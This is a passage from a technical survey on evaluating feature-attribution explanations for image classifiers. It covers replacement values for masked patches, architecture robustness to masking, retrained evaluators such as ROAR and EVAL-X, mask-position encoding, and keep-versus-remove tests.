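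Inpainting uses a generative model to fill in the missing patches. Averaging the classifier's outputs over $m$ plausible fills approximates $P^*$, but requires running the classifier $m$ times per image. Senetaire and colleagues used sampled fills to train selectors, along with a classifier, on pictures that put an MNIST digit next to an item of clothing, with the digit as the label. With about 10% of the pixels selected, the selectors trained with sampled fills picked fewer pixels from the irrelevant clothing than those trained with zeros. On photographs of smiling faces, sampled fills did about as well as a constant fill.

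Inpainting can also give a patch credit for evidence that the generative model supplied. In the horse photographs with a source tag, for example, a generative model that had learned how often the tag appears with horses might fill in a horse around the tag. The classifier would then recognise the generated horse, and the tag would pass the test even if the classifier ignored tags entirely. The result would reflect the correlation between tags and horses in the photographs rather than the classifier's use of the tag.

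*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) presents ROAD ("remove and debias"), an evaluation procedure that fills in missing pixels with **noisy linear imputation**. This method has four steps and doesn't use a generative model.

1. Write an equation for each missing pixel that sets it equal to a weighted mean of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each.
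2. Enter the values of the neighbours that are still present, and leave the missing ones as unknowns.
3. Solve all the equations together.
4. Add a little random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that a network can't learn to spot filled pixels by their exact fit with their neighbours.

If a single missing pixel has direct neighbours of 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8 and diagonal neighbours of 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9, the filled value is 2.8/6 + 2.8/12, or 0.70. Estimating a pixel from its neighbours is reasonable at short range because nearby pixels are strongly correlated. Across the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the correlation is 0.89 for adjacent pixels and 0.82 for diagonal ones.

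Rong and colleagues designed the fill to hide the outline of the mask. When they filled pixels with the mean colour, a small network could identify the filled pixels almost without error. The outline alone can be very informative. A network they trained only on the masks, with no pixel values, reached nearly 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 85% for full images.

They also ranked eight explanation methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first, which leaves the top-ranked pixels in place. When the removed pixels were filled with the mean colour, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.01. With noisy linear imputation, the correlation rose to 0.58, but evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of the 18 it took with the mean colour.

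ROAD removes single pixels, and its fill suits the top-k test, which removes whole patches, less well. The four central pixels of a missing 4×4 patch have only missing neighbours. When only four patches of a digit image are kept, the fill has to compute 720 unknown pixels from 64 known ones, so a bright stroke spreads into a grey haze, even into the gaps of a 3. If all four kept patches are dark, every filled pixel is zero apart from the noise, so dark evidence remains as invisible as it is with zeroing out.

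Attention masking excludes removed patches from the weighted average that a vision transformer uses to combine information from its tokens. Softmax turns raw attention scores into the weights, so three patches with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Excluding the third patch raises the other two weights to 0.73 and 0.27. If the experimenter paints the third patch black instead, its token stays in the average and contributes whatever the network has learned to extract from a black square. Jain and colleagues get the same effect as masking by deleting the tokens after the network has added position information, so the remaining tokens keep their original positions.

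Attention masking also solves the problem of dark evidence, since a kept dark patch has a token and a missing patch has none. It works only on transformers, although *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* adapts the idea to convolutional networks by suppressing the influence of the masked regions. The missing patches must also line up with the tokens. Where they didn't, Jain and colleagues dropped every token that a missing region touched. A network trained only on complete sets of tokens may behave differently when some are missing, and the positions of the remaining tokens still reveal the outline of the mask.

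Token dropping explains only part of ViT-S's advantage. When Jain and colleagues blacked out pixels for ViT-S too, instead of dropping tokens, its bias increased but was still much smaller than ResNet-50's.

### Breast MRI under four kinds of masking

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (September 2026) is the most direct recent comparison of replacement values for removed patches. Its classifier is a vision transformer that processes each breast scan slice by slice and labels it as no lesion, benign or malignant. The study removes patches in steps of 5%, most important first, and measures the area under the classifier's confidence curve. Confidence falls early when the explanation is good, so a lower area is better.

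The inputs were normalised, so zero would have meant average brightness. The study set missing patches to −10, ten standard deviations below the mean, to get a black that no real scan contained, and to +10 for white. "Minimum intensity" means the darkest value in the scan itself. The table shows the random order and three of the six explanation methods: Grad-CAM, its variant HiResCAM, and Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines attention weights with gradients across the layers.

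| Ranking | Black | White | Minimum intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Best method's lead over random | 0.009 | 0.077 | 0.153 | 0.176 |

Under black masking, the best method beats the random order by only 0.009, and their 95% intervals overlap. Under attention masking, the lead is 0.176. HiResCAM does slightly worse than random under black masking but clearly better under attention masking.

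The numbers in the black column are all close to one third, possibly because the classifier returned nearly the same three probabilities for every masked scan. The areas are averages over the three classes, and the three probabilities add up to one, so identical outputs would make the average confidence in each scan's own class exactly one third. Black masking seems to have brought the classifier close to that point almost at once, so it hardly mattered which patches were masked first.

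The problem may be that the replacement value doesn't occur in real scans, rather than that it is black. The minimum intensity is also dark but does occur in real scans, and using it separates the best method from random almost as well as attention masking does. Senetaire and colleagues found something similar when they trained selectors on synthetic data with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They varied the replacement value from −10 to 9, and selection quality dropped sharply outside the range from −1 to 1.

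*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* concludes that the ranking of methods depends on what replaces the removed patches. The evidence that the replacement changes which method ranks first is weak, since Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout are never more than 0.010 apart and their intervals overlap in every column. There is much stronger evidence that the replacement determines whether the test can detect a good explanation at all.

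The study also ran the insertion test, where a higher area is better. Grad-CAM scored 0.637, Gradient Attention Rollout 0.621 and HiResCAM 0.583, against 0.505 for the random order. Over the first 30% of the steps, the part most like a top-k test, Grad-CAM's area was 0.172 and the random order's was 0.126, equivalent to average confidences of about 0.57 and 0.42. The study reports insertion results only for attention masking, so we can't tell from them how much a black background would have distorted a test that keeps patches.

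The test set had only 116 scans, and the classifier was right on 57% of them. The low accuracy doesn't invalidate the comparison, because an explanation can be faithful to a weak classifier. But a classifier that often has low confidence has less of it to lose, so its curves may differ from those of a stronger one. The study covers one task and one architecture, and it doesn't report prediction agreement or average causal effect.

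### Why random patches help some architectures more

The random-patch term in ACE depends on how well a classifier performs with missing patches in general. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, set randomly chosen 16×16 patches to zero in ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. With half the patches missing, ResNet-50 was 0.1% accurate, while DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size, reached 70%. With 90% missing, the larger DeiT-B classified 37% of the images correctly.

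Naseer and colleagues also measured the correlation between each network's internal features before and after masking. At 50% masking, it was 0.13 for ResNet-50 and 0.77 for DeiT-B. Masking therefore greatly changes ResNet-50's internal features as well as its predicted class.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) repeats the experiment with newer networks on 5,000 ImageNet images. Every network classified more than 92% of the intact images correctly. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

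| Network | Type | Half missing, 16×16 patches | 90% missing, 16×16 patches | Half missing, 8×8 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T | newer convolutional, small | 70.1 | 16.7 | 23.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | newer convolutional, large | 88.8 | 33.7 | 58.1 |
| ViT-S | transformer, small | 85.1 | 15.9 | 25.9 |
| ViT-B | transformer, large | 89.2 | 19.7 | 40.0 |
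| Swin-B | transformer with local attention | 93.3 | 53.5 | 88.4 |
| VMamba-B | state space model | 90.9 | 41.6 | 58.3 |

ResNet-50 is an extreme case and doesn't represent convolutional networks in general. ConvNeXt-B nearly matches ViT-B with half the patches missing and beats it with 90% missing. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that RepLKNet, a convolutional network with filters of up to 31×31 pixels, also held up about as well as a vision transformer under moderate masking and better under extreme masking.

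Zeroing smaller patches does more harm, even when the same share of the image is missing. A ViT token usually covers 16×16 pixels, or four of the 8×8 patches. When half of those patches are zeroed at random, only about one token in sixteen stays intact. Swin-B starts from tokens of 4×4 pixels, each of which fits inside a single 8×8 patch, and this may partly explain why it loses so little.

Training, like architecture, affects how accurate a classifier remains when patches are masked. *MixPro* (2023) trains transformers on images mixed using masks, and its DeiT-S was more accurate than an ordinary DeiT-S at every level of masking. *Growing to See* (2026) compares ways of enlarging vision transformers during pretraining. With half the input masked, one strategy kept about 75% of its full-image accuracy, compared with about 52% for the baseline.

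The average causal effect (ACE) can be near zero for both a fragile classifier and a robust one. ResNet-50 fails when a random half of a photograph is blacked out, so an explanation has room to do better, but keeping the half that the explanation selects also leaves 98 black patches, and ResNet-50 may fail for the same reason. Swin-B is right on 93% of the images with a random half missing, so even a perfect selection could add only about seven percentage points. ACE can be large only when the classifier tolerates the black area but still depends on particular patches.

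Khanal and colleagues found that ACE fell steeply on clothing images as they kept more patches, which fits this account. Applying the account to these small two-class networks is an inference from ImageNet, because nobody seems to have published their accuracy on random patches.

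## Which model should judge the masked image

If the original classifier responds erratically to masked images, another model could judge them instead. One option is to retrain the classifier on the masked images that an explanation method produces, so that it is used to mostly black pictures. Another is to train a model on randomly masked images, which also prepares it for black areas but never exposes it to the method's own masks. Scores from these two models and from the original classifier measure different things.

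| Evaluator | Question it answers | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | Does this classifier give the same answer when it receives only these patches? | It may respond to the black area instead of the patches |
| Model retrained on the kept images | Can any model recover the answer from these masked images? | It may learn the answer from the positions of the patches |
| Model trained on randomly masked images | How much do the visible patches reveal about the answer? | It may use evidence that the original classifier ignores |

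Only the first evaluator is the model being explained. Senetaire and colleagues make the same distinction for training, between selectors that learn from the fixed classifier's own responses and selectors that learn through a surrogate. They put L2X in the second group because its network $Q$, not the classifier, processes the masked images during training.

### A code in the choice of patches

Suppose a selector for photographs of two equally common classes, A and B, keeps the top-left patch whenever the photograph shows A and the bottom-right patch whenever it shows B. Both corners contain only background. A predictor trained together with this selector can reach 100% accuracy, because a visible top-left patch always means A. This is called encoding, because the selector classifies the photograph and passes on its answer through the position of the patch. The content of the patch, which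 is presented as the explanation, contains no evidence about the class.

A model retrained on these masked images also reaches 100% agreement, since its training images follow the same rule. The original classifier could not have learned the rule from whole photographs, so its agreement would probably be near 50%. A model trained on random masks would also be near 50%, because the top-left corner was visible equally often for A and B in its training images.

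Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, show that joint training rewards such codes. Naming one of ten digits takes $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, while the position of a single pixel in a 28×28 image can carry 9.6 bits and the choice of 4 patches out of 49 can carry 17.7. They prove that the best joint solution selects at most one feature per image if the image fully determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and the training penalises every extra feature. With more features, the selection can also encode how uncertain the answer is.

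A subtler kind of encoding leaves out a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain. Heart imaging is the best guide to the risk of death when troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more useful when troponin is normal. A selector can pick the heart imaging for one patient and the X-ray for another without ever selecting troponin, because the predictor can recover the troponin result from which test it receives. The explanation then omits troponin, even though it mattered for every patient.

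They tested this on three synthetic datasets with eleven features, where the sign of the last feature decides which formula produces the label. L2X selected that feature in 24.3% to 61.5% of examples, depending on the dataset. Their method, REAL-X, always selected it, but on one dataset 10.7% of its selections were irrelevant features, compared with 1.3% for INVASE, another selector.

Attention weights can also encode the class of the input. In *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2021) trained a sentiment classifier that could attend only to the first five words of a film review and to four filler tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", which they added to every review. The fillers carry no information, so a good explanation would ignore them. In one version of the network, "A" received 68.0% of the attention in positive reviews and 0.1% in negative ones, where "B",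 "C" and "D" together received over 93%. Bai and colleagues suggest first training the later part of the network with random attention, then freezing it and training the attention.

### Ten digits from one pixel

Jethani and colleagues trained L2X on all ten MNIST digits and had it keep only one pixel of each image. Its jointly trained predictor still classified 96.0% of the test digits correctly. One pixel's brightness isn't enough to distinguish ten digits that reliably, so the predictor must have inferred the digit from the pixel's position.

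To detect this, they trained an independent evaluator, EVAL-X. For every training image they draw a random mask $r$ that keeps each pixel with probability one half, regardless of the image. The evaluator then learns to predict the class $y$ from the masked image $m(x, r)$ by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\left[\log q(y \mid m(x, r))\right]$$

The mask doesn't depend on the image, so the evaluator can't learn to predict the class from the mask's shape. All masks are equally likely, so the objective is a plain average over masks. This average is highest when $q$ gives the true probability of each class given any set of visible pixels.

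REAL-X applies the same idea to training. Its predictor learns from randomly masked images, while its selector learns to choose a small set of pixels from which that predictor can identify the class. BASE-X is a control trained in nearly the same way, except that its predictor and selector learn together. For each method, Jethani and colleagues chose the setting that kept the fewest pixels while the method's own predictor scored within five percentage points of the 97.8% achieved by a network trained on whole digits.

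| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same selections |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The fairest comparison is between BASE-X and REAL-X, since they differ mainly in whether the predictor could adapt to the selector. Their scores are within one point of each other when each method's own predictor judges the masked images, but almost 30 points apart when EVAL-X does. BASE-X's selections also visibly encode the digit, marking 1s and 7s with a few pixels or none at all.

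However, REAL-X has an advantage here, because its predictor learns in the same way as the evaluator. EVAL-X is also weak on very small selections. Its training keeps each pixel with probability one half, which leaves about 392 of the 784 visible, so it almost never sees an image with one visible pixel. MNIST's 10,000 test digits include 1,135 ones, and a model that always answered "1" would score 11.35%. The 11.4% may therefore mean that EVAL-X gave one default answer to almost every image, much as the original classifier might. The content of one pixel still can't explain L2X's 96.0%, but a low EVAL-X score isn't an exact measure of how little information the selected pixels contain.

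The same problem would affect the four-patch test. If each of 49 patches stays visible with probability one half, only about one mask in 2.4 billion leaves four or fewer visible. Training on images with exactly $k$ randomly chosen patches visible would avoid this, and ACE already uses such images.

Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X against a more exact standard on the synthetic data, training a separate model for each of the 2,048 possible subsets of the eleven features. They compared areas under the ROC curve, which measure how well a model separates two classes (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). EVAL-X's area was never more than 0.027 below that of the separate models, although the two methods ranked L2X and INVASE in opposite orders on one dataset. With so few features, every subset comes up often in training, so the check can't show how EVAL-X behaves when it sees only one pixel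 out of 784.

The experiments also used chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. The predictors of the three jointly trained methods scored at least 73%, but EVAL-X scored only 51.7% to 54.0% on the same selections. With 300 test images, none of the EVAL-X scores differs reliably from chance. Two radiologists also ranked the selections for 50 X-rays by whether they gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X ranked best, with an average rank of 1.08, while the others ranged from 2.29 to 3.57. This evidence comes from outside the random-mask training, but it mainly supports the plausibility of the selections, because the radiologists judged what a doctor would need rather than what a network used.

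### What a retrained model can recover

Liang and colleagues tried to stop encoding during training. Their selector receives the input and the original model's answer. One network, the approximator, learns to predict that answer from the selected features, and an adversarial approximator learns to predict it from the unselected ones. The selector learns to help the first and hinder the second, which amounts to maximising

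$$I(x_s; y) - I(x_{\bar{s}}; y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information. The second term works against codes because the complement image reveals the mask as well. In the example with two corners, a black top-left corner in the complement image would give away class A just as clearly as a visible one does in the kept image. The adversarial network would learn the rule, and the selector would pay for it.

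They judged the selections with the original model and with new models trained on the masked inputs. On MNIST 3s and 8s, each of nine methods selected 25 of the 784 pixels. For every method, a model retrained on the other 759 pixels recovered between 99.24% and 99.95% of the original predictions. The remaining pixels held so much evidence that scores from the retrained models barely distinguished good explanations from bad ones.

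The retrained model's score for the selected features can also be misleadingly high, as an ablation on film reviews shows. With ten words kept and the adversarial term switched off, a retrained model agreed with the original predictions on 99.33% of the reviews, but the original model agreed on only 78.31%. Padding alone doesn't explain this 21-point gap, because the reviews contained just as much padding with the adversarial term switched on, and the two models then agreed with the original predictions on 98.70% and 98.48%. The more likely explanation is that the selector trained without the adversarial term had encoded the answer in its choice of words, and the retrained model had learned the code.

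The adversarial term may not always prevent this. On two kinds of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, a model retrained on the pixels that Liang and colleagues' method had not selected recovered 99.65% of the original predictions. For seven of the other eight methods, the figure was between 94.40% and 97.35%. Removing 64 pixels can't add evidence about the clothing, yet removing these 64 made the original predictions easier to recover. A leak through the shape of the mask would explain this, and the selector had the original prediction as an input.

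Even without encoding, a trained evaluator's score depends on both the explanation's content and the evaluator's own capacity, as Selbæk and Hammer (2026) point out in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. A stronger network may extract more from the same explanation, so changing the evaluator's architecture can reverse the ranking of two methods. For tabular data, they instead rebuild the model's predictions from the explanation with a fixed additive rule, fitting only an overall level. No such rule exists for a handful of image patches. The nearest equivalent is the original classifier, because it isn't fitted to the explanations.

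### Remove and retrain

The best-known test with a retrained model is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) designed it in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of unfamiliar input.

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image by the explanation's scores.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the mean colour.
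3. Train a new network from scratch on the modified training images, and repeat this five times.
4. Measure its accuracy on the modified test images. A larger fall suggests a better explanation.

The case for retraining rests on a comparison of two ResNet-50 models on ImageNet photographs with a random 90% of the pixels replaced. The ordinary model was 0.5% accurate, while one retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Accuracy on intact photographs was 76.68%. Most of the ordinary model's drop in accuracy therefore came from unfamiliar input, not from missing information.

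Hooker and colleagues used synthetic data to show that evaluating without retraining can make a bad ranking look good. Only 4 of the 16 features carried information, and the researchers removed features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the order look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until the 12 useless features, 75% of the total, were gone.

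On ImageNet and two other photograph collections, three popular methods did no better than a random ranking and usually did worse: gradient maps, integrated gradients (which add up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one) and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals). They also failed to beat a simple edge detector. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did much better than random. Both combine the explanations of 15 noisy copies of the image; SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares, and VarGrad takes their variance.

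Later tests on CIFAR-10 are partly consistent with this. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy fell little until 70% of the pixels were removed for integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, but it fell sooner for Grad-CAM. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also reports good results for Grad-CAM and poor ones for integrated gradients. The first paper suggests that smooth maps may have an advantage, and smoothing one of its own maps improved the result.

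Hooker and colleagues also ran the reverse test, keep and retrain, which is closer to the top-k test. It keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces the rest, so higher accuracy is better. All the methods scored within a narrow range, and they concluded that keeping useful pixels is easier than finding the pixels whose loss lowers accuracy most. This may be because their random baseline, which keeps a random tenth of the pixels, already reaches 63.53% accuracy after retraining, so a good selection can improve on it only to a limited extent.

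ROAR measures how much information about the label remains in the data, which isn't the same as the information the original classifier used. Hooker and colleagues argue that a fall in accuracy very probably means the removed pixels mattered to the original network. They accept that the result is harder to interpret when accuracy doesn't fall, because the removed pixels may have been useless or other pixels may have contained the same information.

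Jethani and colleagues add that a retrained network can learn whatever the masks encode. This effect can be large, since Rong and colleagues found that masks alone supported nearly 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A leak through the mask raises accuracy after retraining, which makes the explanation look better in keep and retrain but worse in ROAR, where high accuracy counts against it.

### The dispute over negative scores

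*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) argues that ROAR evaluated several explanation methods unfairly. Many explanations give signed scores, with negative values for pixels that count against the predicted class. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so pixels with large negative scores stay in the image. These pixels may still show part of the object, and a retrained network can learn to recognise the class from them.

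Even a patch that supports the class can get a negative score. Suppose the raw scores for "3" and "8" are 2.0 and 0 without a certain patch, which gives "3" a probability of 0.88. The patch adds 0.5 to the score for "3" and 2.0 to the score for "8", because both digits contain a similar curve. The probability of "3" falls to 0.62, so an explanation of the probability will score the patch negatively, although the patch raised the raw score for "3". If this patch is among the few left in the modified images, a new network can use it as evidence.

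Cai and colleagues first reproduced the original finding. With 90% of the features removed, gradient maps, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all did worse than random on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL10, another set of small photographs. They then tried ranking features by absolute size, which removes strongly negative features along with strongly positive ones. They also tried keeping the top features instead of removing them, which makes the leftover negative features irrelevant. Integrated gradients came first in every small-scale test that kept the top features, as they had expected from its theory.

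They also replaced full retraining with brief fine-tuning. The version that needs the least computation trains only the last layer of the original classifier, on 10% of the training images. If it also uses 10% of the training epochs, it takes about a hundredth of the computation of full retraining. It also keeps the evaluator closer to the model being explained. However, the last layer can still learn to infer the class from the positions of the kept patches if the frozen layers respond differently to patches in different positions.

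Earlier results from Hooker and colleagues lend some support to the argument about signs. Squaring the scores, which removes the sign, lifted all three basic methods from below the random ranking to slightly above it. But this improvement was small compared with the gains of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, so signs can't account for all of the original result.

Using a method's theoretical merits to validate a test that is meant to judge methods is also somewhat circular. The ImageNet results partly reduce this concern, because integrated gradients did not always score best there, and a test is more credible if its results can contradict the theory. Cai and colleagues measured the area between the accuracy curves for keeping and for removing the top features, where larger is better. Integrated gradients scored 21.50 on ResNet-50 but only 3.31 on a Swin transformer, almost indistinguishable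 from random. A smoothed version scored about 30 on both.

Hooker and colleagues found that keep and retrain barely separated the methods, while Cai and colleagues found clear differences on smaller datasets and with fewer methods. It is therefore unclear how well keep and retrain distinguishes between methods. Either way, the new network may learn from the outline of the mask.

### A definition of encoding

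Until recently, researchers recognised encoding mainly by example. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define it through conditional dependence. The central idea is that the choice of patches still provides information about the answer after their content is known:

$$P(y \mid x_s,\ s \text{ was selected}) \neq P(y \mid x_s)$$

In the two-corner example, A has a probability of 0.5 given only the content of the top-left patch, but knowing that the selector chose this patch raises the probability to 1. An explanation that always kept the same four central patches could be bad, but it would not encode anything because its choice would never vary.

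The definition also covers cases that a random-mask evaluator can miss. Suppose an image has three patches, each light or dark with equal probability, and a classifier outputs the majority shade. A given patch matches the classifier's answer 75% of the time. One selector always keeps the first patch, while another looks at all three and keeps one that belongs to the majority. An ideal random-mask evaluator assigns a probability of 0.75 to the visible patch's shade.

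| Selector | Prediction agreement | Mean probability of the classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always keeps the first patch | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Keeps a patch from the majority | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The second selector encodes, because its choice of a light patch makes the answer certain, while the patch alone does not. It uses no private code, and many people would accept a patch from the majority as a reasonable explanation. But an agreement of 1.00 overstates how much one patch reveals. The mean probability of 0.75 is more accurate, which is another reason to report it beside agreement.

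*Hide&Seek* (2026) mixes each feature with a random replacement, in proportions that the selector learns. A fixed replacement value such as zero would let a jointly trained predictor detect exactly which features are missing. If the mixed inputs have the same distribution as the original ones, the predictor can't distinguish original features from replaced ones, so the outline of the mask can't leak the answer. That match is much harder to achieve for photographs than for independent features.

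### What this means for agreement and ACE

Prediction agreement and ACE normally use the original classifier, which protects them from private codes. L2X's agreement of 0.958, for example, was measured with the original classifier. L2X was trained to predict that classifier's outputs, but the classifier processed no masked images during that training. If the selector had communicated with $Q$ only through an arbitrary code, the classifier could not have decoded it. The one-pixel result of Jethani and colleagues shows what L2X can do when its own predictor is the judge, and it doesn't directly undermine the 0.958 score.

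A frozen classifier can still have odd responses that a selector learns to exploit. If a digit classifier outputs "3" for a blank image, a selector trained to raise agreement could keep four black corner patches for every 3 and patches showing a few distinctive strokes for every 8. The black patches would then work as a code for 3, although the classifier never learned one. The predictions before and after masking would match for all the 3s even though their explanations are empty, and ACE could rise as well.

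The selector of Panda and colleagues is trained with the same classifier that later judges it, so it could learn to exploit how that classifier responds to masks. The most direct form of exploitation is less likely because training uses complement images and the test uses kept images. A gradient map doesn't carry this risk because it isn't adjusted to the classifier's responses to masks.

CAT-XPLAIN uses a single network as both explainer and judge. The network produces the reference answer from the full image, selects the patches, and scores both the image with only those patches and the image with only random patches. Training can therefore improve the scores by changing any of these steps. High agreement and ACE correctly describe how this network behaves, but they don't show that the selected patches contain the visual evidence for the class.

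### An independent check

Checking such a selector with the top-k test requires an evaluator that has never received the selector's masks.

1. Freeze the selector and the classifier, and record the classifier's answers on the full images.
2. Train a separate evaluator to predict those answers from images with $k$ random patches kept, drawing new patches each time an image comes up.
3. Apply the selector to test images that neither network used in training.
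4. Calculate agreement and ACE twice, once with the original classifier and once with the evaluator.
5. Repeat the second step from a few different random starts and with another architecture, to see how much the result depends on the evaluator.

The evaluator is trained to match the classifier's prediction rather than the true label, because the explanation should account for the classifier's mistakes too. One evaluator can serve every explanation method at a given $k$. ROAR takes far more computation because it requires training new networks for each method at each level of removal. Hooker and colleagues created 540 modified datasets and trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in total.

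The two sets of scores can then be read together.

| Original classifier | Random-mask evaluator | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The patches contain evidence that also works on the original classifier |
| High | Low | The selector exploits the classifier's response to masks, or the evaluator is too weak |
| Low | High | The patches are informative, but the classifier ignores them or fails on masked images |
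| Low | Low | The selection is poor, or any success with a jointly trained predictor came from a code |

Swapping masks gives more direct evidence that the mask is a code for the class. The experimenter applies the mask selected for an image of class A to an image of class B. In the example with two corners, the jointly trained predictor would predict A, because it responds only to the mask's position. If the patches were selected for their content, the visible pixels should still affect the prediction. Predicting the class from the mask alone is a weaker test, since useful patches can lie in different places for a 3 and an 8 even when the mask is not a code.

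However, the evaluator can't replace the original classifier. The classifier described earlier recognised horse pictures by their source tag, so an explanation that highlights the horse is wrong. A random-mask evaluator would still give that explanation a high score, because it would have learned that a visible horse usually goes with the answer "horse". The original classifier would expose the mistake, because its support for "horse" weakens when the tag is missing.

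## Keeping patches compared with removing them

Prediction agreement and ACE both depend on the patches kept in the image. An equally simple test removes those patches and keeps the rest, and it can give the opposite result for the same explanation. Two toy classifiers, whose outputs depend only on patches A and B, show how. The either-patch classifier gives the class a probability of 0.95 when at least one of the two patches is visible, and the both-patches classifier does so only when both are visible. Otherwise, each classifier gives a probability of 0.05.

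| Classifier | Full image | Only A kept | Only A removed | A and B kept | A and B removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either patch | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Both patches | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

For the either-patch classifier, A is sufficient but not necessary. Keeping only A preserves the prediction, and removing only A doesn't change it because B remains. For the both-patches classifier, A is necessary but not sufficient, so the prediction changes whether A is the only patch kept or the only patch removed. An explanation that selects both A and B passes both tests on both classifiers, so at $k = 2$ the tests can't distinguish two interchangeable patches from two that work only as a pair.

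The difference between the tests has a simple formula. Let $v(s)$ be the probability of the original class when only the patches in $s$ are visible. Keeping $s$ raises the probability by $v(s) - v(\varnothing)$ compared with a blank image, and removing $s$ lowers it by $v(\text{all}) - v(\bar{s})$ compared with the full image. The loss from removing minus the gain from keeping is

$$v(\text{all}) - v(s) - v(\bar{s}) + v(\varnothing)$$

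This difference measures the interaction between the selected patches and the rest of the image. If the two parts contribute independently, it is zero and both tests give the same number. With A as the selection, it is −0.90 for the either-patch classifier, where A and B are redundant, and +0.90 for the both-patches classifier, where they depend on each other. Anyone who has already run the classifier on the kept and blank images needs only one more run, on the complement image, to calculate it.

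### Kept and removed pixels on the same classifier

Liang and colleagues ran both tests on the original classifier, setting the missing pixels to zero. Each method selected 25 of the 784 pixels for the 3s and 8s, 64 for two kinds of clothing, and 10% of the pixels for ImageNet photographs of gorillas and zebras. The table shows the percentage of images for which the classifier's prediction stayed the same. A good explanation should score high when only its pixels are kept and low when they are removed.

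| Method | Digits, kept | Digits, removed | Clothes, kept | Clothes, removed | Photographs, kept | Photographs, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 98.19 | 68.75 | 58.60 | 76.20 | 55 | 91 |
| Gradient × input | 99.45 | 67.64 | 62.15 | 66.25 | 56 | 95 |
| LIME | 80.37 | 99.75 | 75.63 | 94.30 | 77 | 98 |
| SHAP | 92.74 | 90.83 | 63.29 | 55.78 | 66 | 96 |
| CXPlain | 99.40 | 64.77 | 59.65 | 16.50 | 77 | 96 |
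| INFD | 89.62 | 96.62 | 100.0 | 45.80 | – | – |
| L2X | 91.38 | 91.18 | 77.30 | 87.30 | 78 | 99 |
| VIBI, a variant of L2X | 98.29 | 86.29 | 84.10 | 70.85 | 78 | 98 |
| Liang and colleagues | 99.04 | 74.70 | 97.80 | 66.65 | 83 | 98 |

On the digit images, the classifier made the same prediction 91.38% of the time when it received only the pixels L2X selected, and 91.18% of the time when it received only the other pixels. These percentages add up to 182.56, so the prediction must have stayed the same in both cases for at least 82.56% of the images. For those images, L2X's pixels were sufficient for the prediction but not necessary.

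The gap is wider on the photographs. Keeping only L2X's pixels preserved 78% of the answers, but removing them changed just 1%. The other methods did little better on removal. Even for the plain gradient, which did best, 91% of the answers stayed the same. This is probably because gorillas and zebras are easy to tell apart from almost any part of the body. A zebra has stripes from head to tail, and most of them remain when a tenth of the pixels is missing.

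On the clothing images, CXPlain shows the reverse pattern. The 64 pixels it selected reproduced only 59.65% of the classifier's answers when kept alone, but removing them changed 83.5%. If the classifier had given every image the same answer after the removal, about half of its original answers would have stayed the same, so removing these pixels must have pushed many images towards the opposite class. This fits how CXPlain works, since it learns to predict how much the classifier's error rises when a feature is missing. However, it does this using each image's true label, which the other methods don't have, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

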